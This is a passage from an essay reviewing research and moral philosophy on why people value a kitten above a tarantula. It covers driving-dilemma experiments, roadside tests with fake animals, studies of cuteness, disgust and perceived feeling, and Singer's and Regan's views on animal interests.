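But the result is weak evidence that people are indifferent between animals. Many of the pairs compared different categories, and participants mostly agreed on those, so a model could predict over 90 per cent of the decisions without distinguishing a dog from a boar. A goat, a boar and a deer are also much more alike than a kitten and a tarantula. Sütfeld and colleagues still expected a larger study to show that distinctions between species matter, and saw the dog's high rank as a hint of this.

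A single scale that predicts drivers' choices well overall can also predict poorly for a particular pair of obstacles. The obstacle model gave the man a slightly higher value than the woman and predicted that drivers would sacrifice him 42 per cent of the time, but they did so in four cases out of five. Five decisions are too few to show that the model was wrong.

### What happens when drivers have one second

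Participants chose much less consistently when they had less time. Sütfeld and colleagues estimated the rate of mistakes from trials in which one lane was empty, assuming that anyone who hit the only obstacle did so by accident. Participants hit it in 2.8 per cent of those trials when they had four seconds and in 12 per cent when they had one. The range of values on the scale also shrank by half with the shorter time limit.

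Participants' reluctance to change lanes disappeared under time pressure. They had therefore not simply run out of time to press a key, which would have kept them in their lane more often. They may have misidentified an obstacle, pressed the wrong key, or had no time to weigh one victim against the other. The researchers could not tell whether haste had changed participants' preferences or only added errors.

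Conditions on a real road can be worse. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 works, including a simulator study in which 32 drivers had poor visibility and two seconds to react. Only 62.5 per cent avoided five pedestrians even when doing so would have harmed nobody. This does not show that the others wanted to hit the pedestrians, and a real driver who hits a kitten and misses a tarantula may likewise have made no choice between them.

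Some researchers doubt that such hurried choices deserve much moral weight. In *Researchers use VR to give self-driving cars human ethics*, Silver (2017) reports that the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon compared basing rules for cars on these choices to planning a diet around what one eats when rushed and starving. The comparison is fair for the one-second trials, but less so for the four-second trials if people make much the same choices with unlimited time.

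### Written dilemmas and virtual ones

*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) directly tested whether the experimental method affects people's choices. In the first study, 85 participants chose between single obstacles: a dog, a goat, a boar, or a young, adult or elderly human. Some participants wore a headset and had about four seconds to decide, while others used an ordinary screen with no time limit. Everyone did 20 trials with realistic scenes and 20 with words instead of pictures. A second study, with 93 other participants, left out the animals and added trials with only 1.2 or 1.6 seconds to decide.

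Participants made much the same choices however the researchers presented the dilemmas. They saved children about 90 per cent of the time and elderly people about 10 per cent. The clearest exception was that they saved elderly people somewhat more often in the realistic scenes of the second study, perhaps because they could not easily tell that these people were old. Very short time limits again weakened participants' preferences, but a limit of four seconds had no clear effect. Most participants without a limit answered within about four seconds anyway.

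These results are reassuring about surveys such as the Moral Machine, but less so about its findings on pets. Participants valued animals far below humans, but the comparison between methods is based on the age and sex of human victims, so it doesn't show whether people treat a goat in a written scenario and a goat in a simulator alike. Reading the word "tarantula" may affect people less than seeing one crawl towards the car.

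The agreement between text and virtual reality is also surprising, because responses to other dilemmas differ widely between the two. In one experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi review, 63 per cent of participants in virtual reality pushed a man off a footbridge to save five people, but only 10 per cent endorsed doing so in a survey.

One explanation, suggested by Sütfeld and colleagues, is that in the footbridge case a rule against killing conflicts with the wish to save more people, and the way the case is presented may affect which prevails. Traffic dilemmas mostly require people to compare the victims. If this explanation is right, choices between a kitten and a tarantula should also be fairly stable, because they depend entirely on such a comparison. But deaths in virtual reality are not real, so agreement between two kinds of imagined case cannot show that people would do the same on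 a real road.

### Rubber tarantulas and plastic chicks

In 2012 the engineer and YouTube presenter Mark Rober put a leaf and a rubber tarantula, snake and turtle on the shoulder of a road, one at a time, and recorded how 1,000 drivers reacted. Faunalytics' *Intentional Vehicle-Wildlife Collisions* reports that 60 drivers, or 6 per cent, went out of their way to run over an animal. Of these, 32 hit the tarantula, 18 the snake and ten the turtle. Nobody hit the leaf, so the hits were probably not accidents. MeatEater's *Studies Show 3% of Drivers Swerve to Hit Snakes and Turtles* reports that some drivers stopped to rescue the turtle or the snake, but nobody helped the tarantula.

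Rober's video is the most direct evidence of how drivers treat a tarantula, but it was informal, and Live Science called it "tongue-in-cheek". The percentages are shares of all 1,000 cars, and neither Faunalytics nor MeatEater reports how many cars passed each object. If 250 cars passed each one, 12.8 per cent of the drivers who passed the tarantula hit it, compared with 7.2 per cent for the snake and 4 per cent for the turtle. If Rober left the tarantula out for longer than the other objects, more cars may have passed it, which would explain part of the difference.

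The tarantula was hit more often than the turtle, and longer exposure alone could explain this only if more than three times as many cars passed the tarantula. The evidence for a difference between the tarantula and the snake is much weaker. Even with equal exposure, if drivers were equally likely to hit either animal, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 18 would occur by chance about one time in 15.

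A peer-reviewed experiment from southern Brazil comes closer to the kitten and the tarantula because it includes an appealing animal as well as a spider. In *Less charismatic animals are more likely to be “road killed”*, Mesquita, Lipinski and Polidoro (2015) put realistic plastic spiders, snakes and chicks, and real leaves, on three roads. They chose straight stretches, placed the objects on parts of the road where cars seldom drive, and counted only vehicles travelling well apart from others.

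Drivers hit the spiders and snakes significantly more often than the chicks or the leaves. Hit rates did not differ significantly between spiders and snakes, or between chicks and leaves. Some drivers stopped and turned back to rescue a chick, but nobody tried to rescue a spider or a snake. Twice, pedestrians attacked a plastic snake with stones and pieces of wood.

Drivers hit the spider more often than the leaf, which suggests that some of them aimed at it. If they had just failed to notice a small dark spider, they would have run over it about as often as the leaf. The comparison with the chick tests another possibility, that some people enjoy crushing any small object that looks more interesting than a leaf. Those people should have enjoyed crushing the chick as well.

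### How many drivers aim at animals?

The best-known estimate, that about 3 per cent of drivers hit reptiles on purpose, comes largely from an experiment on a road beside Lake Erie in Canada. For *Incidence of Intentional Vehicle-Reptile Mortality*, Ashley, Kosloski and Petrie (2007) put a fake snake, a fake turtle, a disposable cup and a line of grease in the centre of the road, where wheels rarely go. They recorded the first 500 suitable vehicles to pass each object.

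The published percentages and ratios imply about 31 hits on the snake, 22 on the turtle, 16 on the cup and 13 on the grease. 5.3 per cent of drivers hit a reptile and 2.6 per cent ran over the grease. The researchers treated the grease figure as the rate of accidental hits and subtracted it to estimate that 2.7 per cent of drivers hit a reptile on purpose.

The result depends on which control is used. If some drivers aim at any object in the road, the cup is a better control, and subtracting its hit rate leaves 2.1 per cent. But some drivers may have steered away from reptiles they would otherwise have hit by accident, in which case more drivers aimed at the reptiles than the subtraction suggests. The figure of 2.7 per cent is therefore a rough estimate even for that road.

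Ashley and colleagues also recorded 33 drivers who stopped to rescue a reptile, slightly more than the estimated number who hit one on purpose. Men and women stopped at similar rates, but men hit the reptiles about four times as often (6.2 per cent against 1.5 per cent). According to MeatEater, drivers rescued the snake 17 times, which leaves 16 rescues for the turtle. Drivers hit the snake more often than the turtle but rescued it about as often, so an average attitude to snakes would hide how sharply drivers disagree about them.

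Other experiments suggest that some drivers aim for snakes but few aim for turtles. Wilkinson and Derting report in *Driver bias in intentional wildlife-vehicle collisions* that drivers in Kentucky hit a model snake significantly more often than a turtle or a red cup, but hit the turtle no more often than the cup. Faunalytics describes a Kansas experiment from the 1980s in which drivers hit rubber snakes more often than a piece of hose.

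In another Brazilian study, *Intentional snake road-kill* (2014), Secco, Ratton and colleagues used hidden cameras to film metre-long cloth snakes and green plastic bottles, both weighted with sand, on the road. They counted a hit as intentional only if the vehicle left its natural path and clearly moved towards the object. Drivers deliberately hit the snakes 42 times and the bottles 31 times, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that some drivers on long journeys will run over any small object.

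That conclusion is plausible but a little too strong. The test compared daily totals over only four days, which is too short to detect anything but a large difference. Still, 31 drivers swerved to hit a bottle, and presumably few of them did so out of dislike for the object. A study that used only animal decoys would have counted all such drivers as hostile to wildlife.

Many collisions involve no decision about the animal. In *Protecting the protected*, Collinson, Marneweck and Davies-Mostert laid a plastic snake across roads in a South African national park. Among drivers who kept to the speed limit, visitors hit the snake 19 per cent of the time and staff 7 per cent. Visitors may have been looking for larger animals. In the study as a whole, fewer than 2 per cent of drivers who slowed down, stopped or swerved hit the snake, compared with 36 per cent of those who did not react. Any driver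 who visibly swerved to hit the snake would be among the 2 per cent, so inattention seems to have caused far more of the hits than malice did.

### What people say and what they do

In a survey in Australia's Northern Territory, 25 per cent of people said they intentionally ran over cane toads, a toxic invasive species. Beckmann and Shine, in *Do drivers intentionally target wildlife on roads?* (2012), compared these answers with how often drivers hit models of toads, frogs and snakes on a rural highway. Drivers hit the model toads no more often than chance would predict, and no more often than any other model.

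The survey respondents may have answered truthfully, since someone can have run over a few toads in their life yet drive past most toads without noticing them. But if a quarter of drivers regularly aimed at toads, the model toads should have been hit more often. Some respondents may also have exaggerated, because killing an invasive pest can sound like a public service.

People in Perth overstated their willingness to rescue animals. In *Surveying Attitudes toward Reptiles on Roads*, Wolfe, Fleming and Bateman (2019) asked motorists online about collisions with ten kinds of animals. Respondents rated their likelihood of rescuing the animal at 7.1 out of 10 on average. The researchers then put rubber snakes, lizards and control objects on the shoulder of a city road and watched 1,500 motorists. One tried to rescue a lizard, none deliberately hit a reptile, and 79 per cent ignored whatever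 was there.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The average of 7.1 covers all ten kinds of animals, the survey respondents did not necessarily use the road, and some of the 1,500 motorists passed only a control object. But these differences could hardly explain the gap between a stated likelihood of seven out of ten and a single rescue. The more obvious explanation is that making a promise in a survey takes no effort, whereas a rescue means noticing the lizard, finding somewhere to stop and walking back along a busy road. Similarly, Ramp, Wilson and Croft (2016) found that most of the drivers they surveyed considered collisions with wildlife serious, but that this concern did not make them willing to drive differently.

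People are also poor at predicting what will influence them. Before testing warning signs in the national park, Collinson and colleagues asked 235 followers of a conservation group's Facebook page which animal on a sign would most likely change drivers' behaviour. The followers ranked the cheetah first and the snake last. On the road, a sign showing a snake, placed 100 metres before the plastic snake, prevented the most collisions, perhaps because it prompted drivers to look for something small.

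Survey answers err in both directions, so no single correction could turn them into predictions of behaviour. Australians overstated how often they killed toads and how often they would rescue animals, while answers about imagined caged mice understated how many people would really press the button.

Surveys seem to do better at ranking animals than at predicting how many people will act. In a 2016 survey by Crawford and Andrews that Faunalytics describes, drivers said that hitting a snake would distress them less than hitting a cat, a dog, a turtle or any of five other animals. Drivers on real roads also tended to treat snakes worse than turtles or chicks. Survey rankings are not fully reliable, though, since drivers did not single out cane toads on the road despite what so many people had said.

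### Swerving to kill is a different choice

The 60 drivers who make up Rober's 6 per cent could have hurt nothing by staying in their lane, so the figure doesn't measure how many drivers would save a kitten from a tarantula. In Foot's terms, they broke the negative duty not to injure, which a driver who must hit one animal or the other cannot keep. Someone can consistently drive round every spider and still hit one when the only alternative is to hit a kitten.

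A driver only has to place the kitten above the tarantula on the value-of-life scale to save the kitten, but has to place the tarantula below an empty lane to swerve onto the shoulder and crush it. Sütfeld and colleagues assumed that nobody in their simulator would do that, and counted it as a mistake whenever a driver hit something while the other lane was empty. This was reasonable with goats and children, but some drivers might hit a tarantula deliberately.

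The motives can differ as well. Fear or disgust could lead a driver to swerve to hit a spider, but so could boredom, and a bored driver might just as readily hit a bottle. The drivers who passed Rober's tarantula without swerving reveal even less about their preferences. They would have driven past in the same way whether almost all of them would save a kitten over a tarantula or many didn't care which animal died.

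Rescues come closer to showing concern for the animal, since a driver who turns back for a chick gives up time for its sake. But rescuing a spider also means going near it, and a driver too frightened to pick one up might still be willing to steer around it. Steering around an animal takes little time or courage. Mesquita and colleagues noticed that drivers often did this for the chicks and rarely for the spiders or snakes. That is probably the closest real drivers have come to showing the preference for the kitten, though the researchers did not count how often it happened.

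## Why people rank a kitten above a tarantula

When drivers steer around a chick but not a spider, their choice shows which animal they favour but not why. Psychologists have mostly used two methods to find the reasons. Some ask people to rate many real animals and check which traits go with a high rank. These ratings can include cats and spiders, but the two differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. Others invent an animal, change one trait in its description, and see whether people treat it differently. This isolates the effect of one trait but does not show how much that trait contributes when people compare a real kitten with a real tarantula.

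### Likeness to humans

Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, showed about 3,500 people pairs of photographs of organisms online. They asked some participants which of the two they would spare if both were in danger of death, a choice similar to a driving dilemma. They asked the others whose feelings or emotions they could better understand. Participants saw only the photographs. The 52 species included humans, chimpanzees, a shark, a spider, a tick and an oak tree. The researchers analysed the answers of 2,347 European adults.

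Each species' score was the proportion of its pairings in which people chose it. The longer ago a species' ancestors split from those of humans, the lower it scored. Cats and humans last shared an ancestor a little under 100 million years ago, while spiders and humans last shared one more than 600 million years ago. Based on the researchers' fitted curves, people would spare an animal as closely related to them as a cat about 30 percentage points more often than one as distantly related as a spider. The gap would be about 50 points when people choose which animal's feelings they understand better.

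These figures measure how each kind of animal fares against random opponents, and they probably understate the advantage of a kitten, which is both domestic and young. The researchers left out domestic species because breeders may have shaped them to suit human tastes, and young animals because a juvenile appearance can attract more empathy.

Miralles and colleagues think people respond to visible features that resemble their own, such as a head at the front of the body, since a photograph doesn't show evolutionary distance. Scallops and echinoderms, the group that includes starfish, have no obvious head. Their empathy scores were about as low as those of plants and fungi, though these animals are much more closely related to humans.

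Likeness to humans can't fully explain the tarantula's low rank, because a snail, a shrimp and a beetle are exactly as distant from humans as a spider is. Something else also matters for the tick, because people felt they understood its feelings about as well as those of similar animals but were much less willing to spare it. The researchers suspect an aversion to parasites, though they point out that people were surprisingly willing to spare the great white shark, which also threatens humans.

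Animals more closely related to humans also tend to be furrier and more familiar than a spider, and people credit them with richer minds. A strong correlation between evolutionary distance and people's rankings may therefore combine the effects of several causes.

### What people think animals feel

Faunalytics' *Not All Companion Animals Are Seen As Equal* describes a survey in which 734 people rated 16 kinds of pet, including cats and tarantulas, on memory, learning, intelligence, attachment to their owners and capacity to suffer. Mammals came first on every measure. A group labelled arthropods came last. It contained the tarantula, a stick insect and a giant snail, although snails are molluscs. Even for this group, participants rated the capacity to suffer above the other abilities. They seem to have thought that a tarantula can suffer, though less than a cat.

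Such beliefs are associated with moral judgements. In *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025), 163 British students read about two criminals who had each captured a victim. Some students read that the criminals would kill their victims painlessly, and others that they would torture them and let them go. The students then compared the two crimes for every pairing of a person, an orangutan, a dog, an octopus, a cow, a pigeon and an ant. They used a five-point scale centred on zero, and a higher score means that they judged a crime worse than those against the other victims. Killing the dog averaged 0.51 and killing the ant −1.01.

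The students' ratings of how much each victim could feel predicted these judgements, and adding their ratings of how well it could think did not improve the prediction. The students rated the ant as slightly better at thinking than the pigeon but less able to feel, and they considered it worse to kill the pigeon.

Correlations like this could also run the other way. Someone who loathes spiders, or has just killed one, may find it comforting to believe that spiders feel very little. To avoid this problem, Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2020), in *When is it wrong to eat animals?*, used fictional animals, which nobody had an opinion about beforehand. Students read about 16 of them, each of which had or lacked one characteristic, and judged how wrong it would be to eat the animal.

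Learning that an animal could feel pain or shame, share another's feelings or seek comfort from its companions had some of the largest effects, while learning that it could use tools, find its way around or play had some of the smallest. Across the 16 characteristics, the more a characteristic made an animal seem capable of feeling, the more it tended to make eating the animal seem wrong (a correlation of 0.82 in one study and 0.62 in another). Seeming capable of thinking had no reliable correlation with how wrong eating the animal seemed. The researchers' example of play was chasing balls, so a kitten chasing a ball may appeal to people, but they probably don't take its play as a sign of moral importance.

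Intelligence nevertheless had a large effect in another experiment. In *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) asked 59 Americans to imagine that scientists had discovered an alien species called trablans and were considering hunting them for food. Of the participants who read that trablans solved problems and used tools, 93.5 per cent voted against hunting them, compared with 60.7 per cent of those who read that trablans could not learn even simple rules. The two groups' ratings of the trablans' moral standing differed by 0.84 standard deviations, which psychologists usually count as a large effect.

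These results can be reconciled because people who hear that an animal is clever tend to assume that it also feels more. In the experiments by Leach and colleagues, ratings of intelligence and feeling always rose and fell together to some extent. The trablans' cleverness may have protected them partly because it made them seem sensitive. Beliefs about feeling therefore probably matter more than beliefs about intelligence when people compare the kitten and the tarantula, although few people would consider the two separately.

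### Perceived harmfulness

Beliefs about an animal's mind don't explain how people rank the tick, and they may not fully explain the tarantula's unpopularity. *Cruel nature* (Piazza, Landy and Goodwin, 2014) argues that people also give an animal less moral standing if they believe it has a harmful disposition. The paper reports four online surveys of Americans, which Faunalytics' *Cruel Nature* summarises. Participants rated photographs of real animals in one survey and read about an alien species in another. In the other two, they considered a stray dog whose traits and behaviour the researchers varied.

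People gave harmful animals lower moral standing even after the researchers accounted for how intelligent and able to feel the animals seemed. People could therefore rank a spider below a kitten even if they believed the spider could feel just as much.

In the two surveys about the dog, an animal's disposition to do harm was the main thing that counted against it, not its power to act on that disposition. Someone who learns that a tarantula's venom is too weak to endanger a person has learned only about its power, and may still think of it as a creature that would hurt people if it could. This may also be why some drivers went out of their way to crush Rober's rubber tarantula, even though a spider on the road can't hurt a person in a car.

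Participants also cared mostly about harm to humans. A kitten will grow into a cat that may kill birds and mice, but on this evidence that should lower its ranking only slightly. If people counted all the harm predators do, they might not rank a pet cat with access to a garden above a tarantula.

### Cuteness and beauty

Kittens have what the zoologist Konrad Lorenz called the baby schema, a set of features common to the young of many species. *Animal Images Database* (Possidónio, Graça and colleagues, 2019) lists a large, rounded head, chubby cheeks, big eyes and a small nose. People find these features cute, which makes them want to look after whatever has them. The paper also describes earlier research in which pictures of baby farm animals aroused more tenderness than pictures of adults and made people less keen to eat the meat. A young tarantula doesn't benefit from this effect, because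 it looks much like a small adult.

Beauty has a similar effect that does not depend on babyish features. In *Beyond aesthetic judgment* (Klebl, Luo and Bastian, 2020), people gave more moral standing to beautiful animals than to ugly ones. The first study used fish, butterflies and birds, according to the magazine The Psychologist. Comparing beautiful and ugly animals of the same broad kind helps rule out differences in how much they can feel, since an ugly butterfly presumably feels as much as a pretty one.

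The researchers found the same effect with landscapes and buildings, which have no minds. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on participants assuming that pretty butterflies have richer minds. In two later studies, Klebl and co-authors (2021) found that beauty raised an animal's moral standing whatever people thought of its mind, harmfulness, familiarity or similarity to humans.

Purity may explain why people want to protect beautiful animals. In the study of fish, butterflies and birds, participants also said how much each animal made them think of something pure. Once the researchers took these answers into account, beauty had no direct effect on the desire to protect the animals. If this explanation is right, an animal benefits from being beautiful because people treat beauty as the opposite of contamination, which provokes disgust.

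The preference for attractive animals affects conservation. People are more willing to help a species if they find it beautiful, according to research reviewed in *Human Attitude toward Reptiles* (Janovcová, Rádlová and colleagues, 2019). Zoos also keep more individuals of the species that people consider beautiful, whether mammals, parrots, turtles or boas. *Influence of Aesthetic Appreciation of Wildlife Species on Attitudes towards Their Conservation* (Roque de Pinho, Grilo and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence that an animal's looks influence conservation policy-makers more than scientific criteria do. Klebl and co-authors suggest using beautiful species to raise money that also pays for protecting plainer ones.

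### Fear and disgust

Fear and disgust both make people avoid an animal. Fear prepares the body to fight or flee from something that could attack, while disgust keeps people away from things that could contaminate them or make them ill. A driver may feel both about a tarantula on the road, despite having little reason to in a closed car.

Janovcová and colleagues studied fear and disgust in people's reactions to reptiles. They had Czech adults rate the animals in two sets of 127 photographs for fear, disgust or beauty. Each set included one species from every reptile subfamily. Between 122 and 188 people gave each kind of rating for each set.

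People found frightening lizards more disgusting and less beautiful than other lizards. Among snakes, however, the most frightening species also tended to be the most beautiful. Crocodiles frightened people without being especially disgusting. No reptile was both disgusting and beautiful, and in every group people found the most disgusting species the least beautiful.

This suggests that disgust harms an animal's standing more than fear does. An animal that is only frightening can still be magnificent, and people may want to save it for that reason, as many did with the great white shark, but a disgusting animal lacks that appeal. The study did not include spiders, but Janovcová and colleagues note that invertebrates and rats disgust people much more than reptiles do. If that holds for tarantulas, the driver's disgust may matter more than their fear.

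The ratings also depended more on body shape than on danger. People grouped snakes with legless lizards and worm lizards, most of which are harmless, and their reactions to long-bodied lizards with tiny legs fell in between. Similarly, a person who has learned to recognise a few dangerous spiders might react the same way to anything with eight long legs.

Researchers disagree about whether people are born with a tendency to fear animals such as snakes and spiders or learn it. Janovcová and colleagues set out the evolutionary argument for snakes. Deadly vipers lived in the parts of Africa where humans evolved, so people who reacted quickly to snakes were more likely to survive. In experiments, humans and other primates do notice snakes faster than they notice flowers, mushrooms or other animals. However, people can notice an animal quickly without fearing it. The argument is also weaker for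 spiders, because few of them can kill a person and fearing them would have saved far fewer lives.

People may also learn to prefer some animals to others. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, observes that children's stories, household pets and the media mostly acquaint people with mammals, while other animals appear less often or as threats. But this does not explain why storytellers made villains of spiders and not of snails. A slight inborn wariness of spiders could have given them the idea, and the stories could then have turned wariness into fear. The inborn and learned explanations are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about how much each contributes.

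Ragusa reports that people often feel more compassion for octopuses, bees and fish after learning about their intelligence, cooperation or parental care. Learning about tarantulas is more likely to raise their ranking if people's dislike of them comes mainly from what they have heard than if it is an inherited reaction to the way a spider looks.

### Pets, food and vermin

People can also give the same animal more or less moral standing depending on the category they put it in. Piazza and Loughnan gave 89 people the same description of a highly intelligent animal, but told some that it was a pig, others that it was a tapir (a wild relative of the horse and the rhinoceros) and the rest that it was an alien called a trablan. On a scale from 0 to 100, the tapir's moral standing averaged 78, the trablan's 74 and the pig's 49.

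The researchers then described one of the three animals to each of 143 British pork-eaters as either clever or stupid, and said that people somewhere farm it for meat. Being described as clever raised the standing of tapirs and trablans but not of pigs, even though participants accepted that the pigs were clever. Piazza and Loughnan conclude that people set aside inconvenient facts about animals they eat themselves. In a further study, people predicted that learning how intelligent pigs are would make others care much more about them, but the same information did little to change their own attitudes.

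Dislike can lead people to rank some animals below others, much as a wish to go on eating meat can. That wish does not explain why people rank a kitten above a tarantula, since most people in the countries where these studies took place eat neither. *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern Towards a Broad Range of Animal Categories* (Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) compared popular animals such as rabbits and butterflies with unpopular ones such as rats and wasps. Meat-eaters gave the popular animals much more moral standing, while vegetarians and vegans gave the two groups fairly similar standing.

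This is not because vegetarians think all animals have equally rich minds. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 41 students rated animals' mental abilities, and both vegetarians and meat-eaters put spiders, flies and fish below mammals. Perhaps vegetarians apply a principle that protects even animals they find unappealing. But they also liked many of the unpopular animals more than meat-eaters did, so they may have had less dislike to overcome.

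Being a pet raises a kitten's rank, but it may not do much for a tarantula's. The survey that Faunalytics describes covered only companion animals, and people still thought much less of the arthropods' minds. Possidónio and colleagues found that pet owners rate animals in general as slightly cuter and more capable of feeling than other people do, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Most of those owners kept dogs or cats, and someone who has lived with a tarantula for ten years might judge it very differently.

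### Cattle as the standard of beauty

In most of these studies, the participants were Europeans or North Americans, whose tastes in animals may differ from other people's. Roque de Pinho and colleagues interviewed 191 Maasai, most of whom had no formal schooling, in three communities of herders and farmers around Amboseli National Park in southern Kenya. In Maa, the local language, a common word for "beautiful" can also mean "good" or "harmless", so the researchers asked which wild animals please the eye and which have a bad appearance.

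People in the same communities disagreed sharply. Elephants, lions, rhinoceroses, wildebeest and buffaloes appeared on both lists. One elder liked to watch an elephant reach into a tree with its trunk, while another complained about elephants' colour and loose flesh. Some people were puzzled by the idea that a wild animal could be beautiful.

Those who admired wild animals often compared them with cattle. One elder thought the eland, a large antelope, was so like a cow that he wanted to breed it with his own cattle, but a young woman wanted buffaloes gone because each one "looks like a fake bull". Likeness mattered to these people, as it did to the Europeans in the study by Miralles and colleagues, but they looked for likeness to cattle, which they lived with and depended on.

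The researchers also asked people which animals they would rescue if wildlife were disappearing and God gave them the power to save some, and which they would make disappear. Gazelles were the most popular choice for rescue (45 per cent), while elephants (43 per cent) and hyenas (42 per cent) were the most popular choices for removal. The researchers then estimated how important various explanations were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Finding giraffes beautiful scored 0.91 as an explanation for wanting to rescue them, and finding hyenas ugly scored 0.99 for wanting to remove them. Whether a household earned money from wildlife had no consistent effect.

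Ugliness and danger are hard to separate in these answers. One elder wondered whether he disliked looking at buffaloes simply because they are dangerous. But some people who hated or feared lions still enjoyed watching them, and one would have rescued them for that reason. People can admire an animal that scares them, as the Czechs did with snakes they found both beautiful and frightening.

Janovcová and colleagues say that people in different cultures largely agree about which animals are beautiful. The disagreement among individuals in the Kenyan interviews does not necessarily contradict this, because two societies can have similar average rankings even if people within each disagree. The interviews provide little evidence about spiders, though, because people talked mostly about large mammals.

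### How much each cause explains

Possidónio and colleagues collected ratings that allow a rough estimate by having 509 Portuguese adults judge pictures of 120 animals on scales from 1 to 7. Each person rated 12 animals, and about 50 people rated each picture. A cat was among the animals that people found especially cute and most wanted to protect. The table compares the average ratings for mammals with those for arachnids (which include spiders and scorpions) and for lobsters, shrimps and their relatives.

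| Average rating (1 to 7) | Mammals | Arachnids | Lobsters, shrimps and relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to feel | 5.83 | 3.89 | 3.98 |
| Capacity to think | 5.26 | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| Similarity to humans | 3.72 | 1.76 | 1.70 |
| Danger to humans | 3.62 | 5.32 | 2.83 |
| Cuteness | 5.50 | 2.01 | 2.78 |
| Desire to care for or protect | 5.34 | 2.44 | 3.32 |

People see the lobster group and arachnids as about equally capable of feeling and thinking, and about equally similar to humans. Yet they want to protect arachnids less, by 0.88 points. The gap between mammals and arachnids is 2.90 points, so roughly 30 per cent of it seems to come from something that distinguishes spiders and scorpions from other arthropods, such as danger, ugliness or disgust. The other 70 per cent separates mammals from arthropods in general, and could come from perceived ability to feel and think, likeness to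 humans or cuteness.

This is only a rough division. People eat lobsters and shrimps, which may make them less inclined to protect these animals. If so, the comparison understates how much spiders' bad reputation reduces people's willingness to protect them. The average for mammals includes tigers, so a kitten would probably score higher for cuteness and lower for danger. Wanting to protect an animal is also different from choosing it over another. Arachnids (2.52) and mammals (2.38) scored almost the same on whether it is acceptable to kill the animal for human consumption, presumably because few people in Portugal want to eat a spider.

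It is harder to say how much of the larger share comes from cuteness. Possidónio and colleagues found that cuteness predicted the desire to protect animals much more strongly than the capacity to feel did (standardised coefficients of 0.60 and 0.08). But their analysis compared people, not animals, so it shows that people who find animals cuter also feel more protective of them. It does not explain why the same person prefers a cat to a spider.

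The averages for the 12 groups of animals in the database address that question more directly. Across the groups, the desire to protect correlates at 0.99 with cuteness and 0.90 with the capacity to feel. Its correlation with danger is about zero, because people want to protect many dangerous mammals but have little desire to protect harmless worms and clams. Danger may still lower the tarantula's rank, as the experiments on harmfulness suggest, but it cannot be the main reason people care about some kinds of animals more than others.

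The 0.99 correlation for cuteness may be so high because people who call an animal cute partly mean that they would like to look after it, in which case the two questions measure much the same feeling. Cuteness and the capacity to feel are also correlated at 0.93, so 12 averages cannot show which of them matters more. The experiments show only that beauty and perceived feeling can each raise an animal's standing when the other stays the same.

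The most likely explanation is that people favor the kitten mainly because it is cute and seems to feel a great deal, though nobody has measured how much each of these matters. Dislike of the spider adds a smaller but substantial amount, and disgust probably contributes more to that dislike than fear does. Separating cuteness from perceived feeling would take an experiment in which people choose between an ugly animal that they believe suffers intensely and a cute one that they believe feels almost nothing.

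## How much a kitten and a tarantula can suffer or lose

A driver choosing for the animals' own sake would consider only how much each can suffer and how much it would lose by dying, not whether it has an owner or whether people find it beautiful or disgusting. Philosophers disagree about how to compare such losses between species, and biologists know much less about the minds of tarantulas than about those of cats.

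### Equal consideration of interests

Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests requires people to give similar interests the same weight, whoever has them. A pain of a given intensity and length is equally bad whether a person, a kitten or a tarantula feels it.

This does not mean treating every animal alike. Singer compares slapping a horse, which may hardly feel it through its thick skin, with slapping a baby just as hard. Slapping the baby is worse because it hurts more. But hitting the horse with a stick hard enough to cause the same pain would be just as bad.

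Where pain is concerned, the principle therefore favours whichever animal the collision would hurt more.

Singer treats death differently from pain. Herzog reports that Singer considers the deaths of some 3,000 people in the attack on the World Trade Center a greater tragedy than the slaughter of millions of American chickens the same day. One reason is the grief of the victims' families and friends. Another is his view that death is more tragic for beings with a vivid sense of their own existence over time.

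*Life Plan, Subject of a Life, or Sentience* (2016) discusses the claim, which it traces to Singer's *Animal Liberation*, that death itself, as opposed to suffering, does not harm animals that have no plans for their lives. Presumably neither kittens nor tarantulas have such plans. If the claim is true, a car that killed either animal instantly would not harm it, and it would not matter which one the car hit. But a kitten that dies misses years of food, warmth and play that it would have enjoyed without planning to.

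### Regan's lifeboat

Regan thought that adding up interests was the wrong way to do ethics. In his theory, every "subject-of-a-life" has equal inherent value, regardless of how useful it is to others or how pleasant its experiences are. According to Abbate, in *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations*, this group includes at least every normal mammal over the age of one. An adult cat therefore belongs to it, but a kitten and a tarantula are not clear cases.

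Regan nevertheless held that if four humans and a dog are in a lifeboat that can carry only four of them, the dog should go overboard. He argued that death harms an animal by taking away its opportunities for satisfaction, and that a human loses more of them than a dog. Under his "worse-off principle", one should prevent the greatest harm that any single individual faces, however many others suffer lesser harms, so he would have sacrificed even a million dogs to save the humans.

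Critics found this inconsistent with equal inherent value, and with Regan's demand for an end to all harmful experiments on animals. In a 1985 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Regan replied that laboratories force animals to run risks for others' benefit, whereas the dog in the lifeboat is already in the same danger as everyone else.

Singer answered with a hypothetical virus that is fatal to both dogs and humans. Nobody has forced the dogs into danger, and scientists can find a cure only through experiments that kill some of the infected. Singer argued that if the dog should go overboard, Regan must also allow scientists to experiment on the dogs. Since Regan holds that numbers make no difference, he must prefer experimenting on a million dogs to experimenting on one human. A utilitarian would decide that the dogs' losses were greater once enough dogs were involved.

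In *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*, Edwards argues that Regan abandons his own principles in the case of the dog, and that he is right to do so because he should give up his belief in equal worth. The case doesn't require him to give up that belief. Michael (1997), in *Environmental Egalitarianism and ‘Who do you Save?’ Dilemmas*, distinguishes equal treatment from the claim that lives are equally valuable, and Regan can accept equal treatment while thinking that some individuals have more to lose. Singer's objection about numbers is harder to answer. If a kitten loses more by dying than a tarantula does, and tarantulas have rights, the worse-off principle implies that a driver should kill a million tarantulas to save one kitten.

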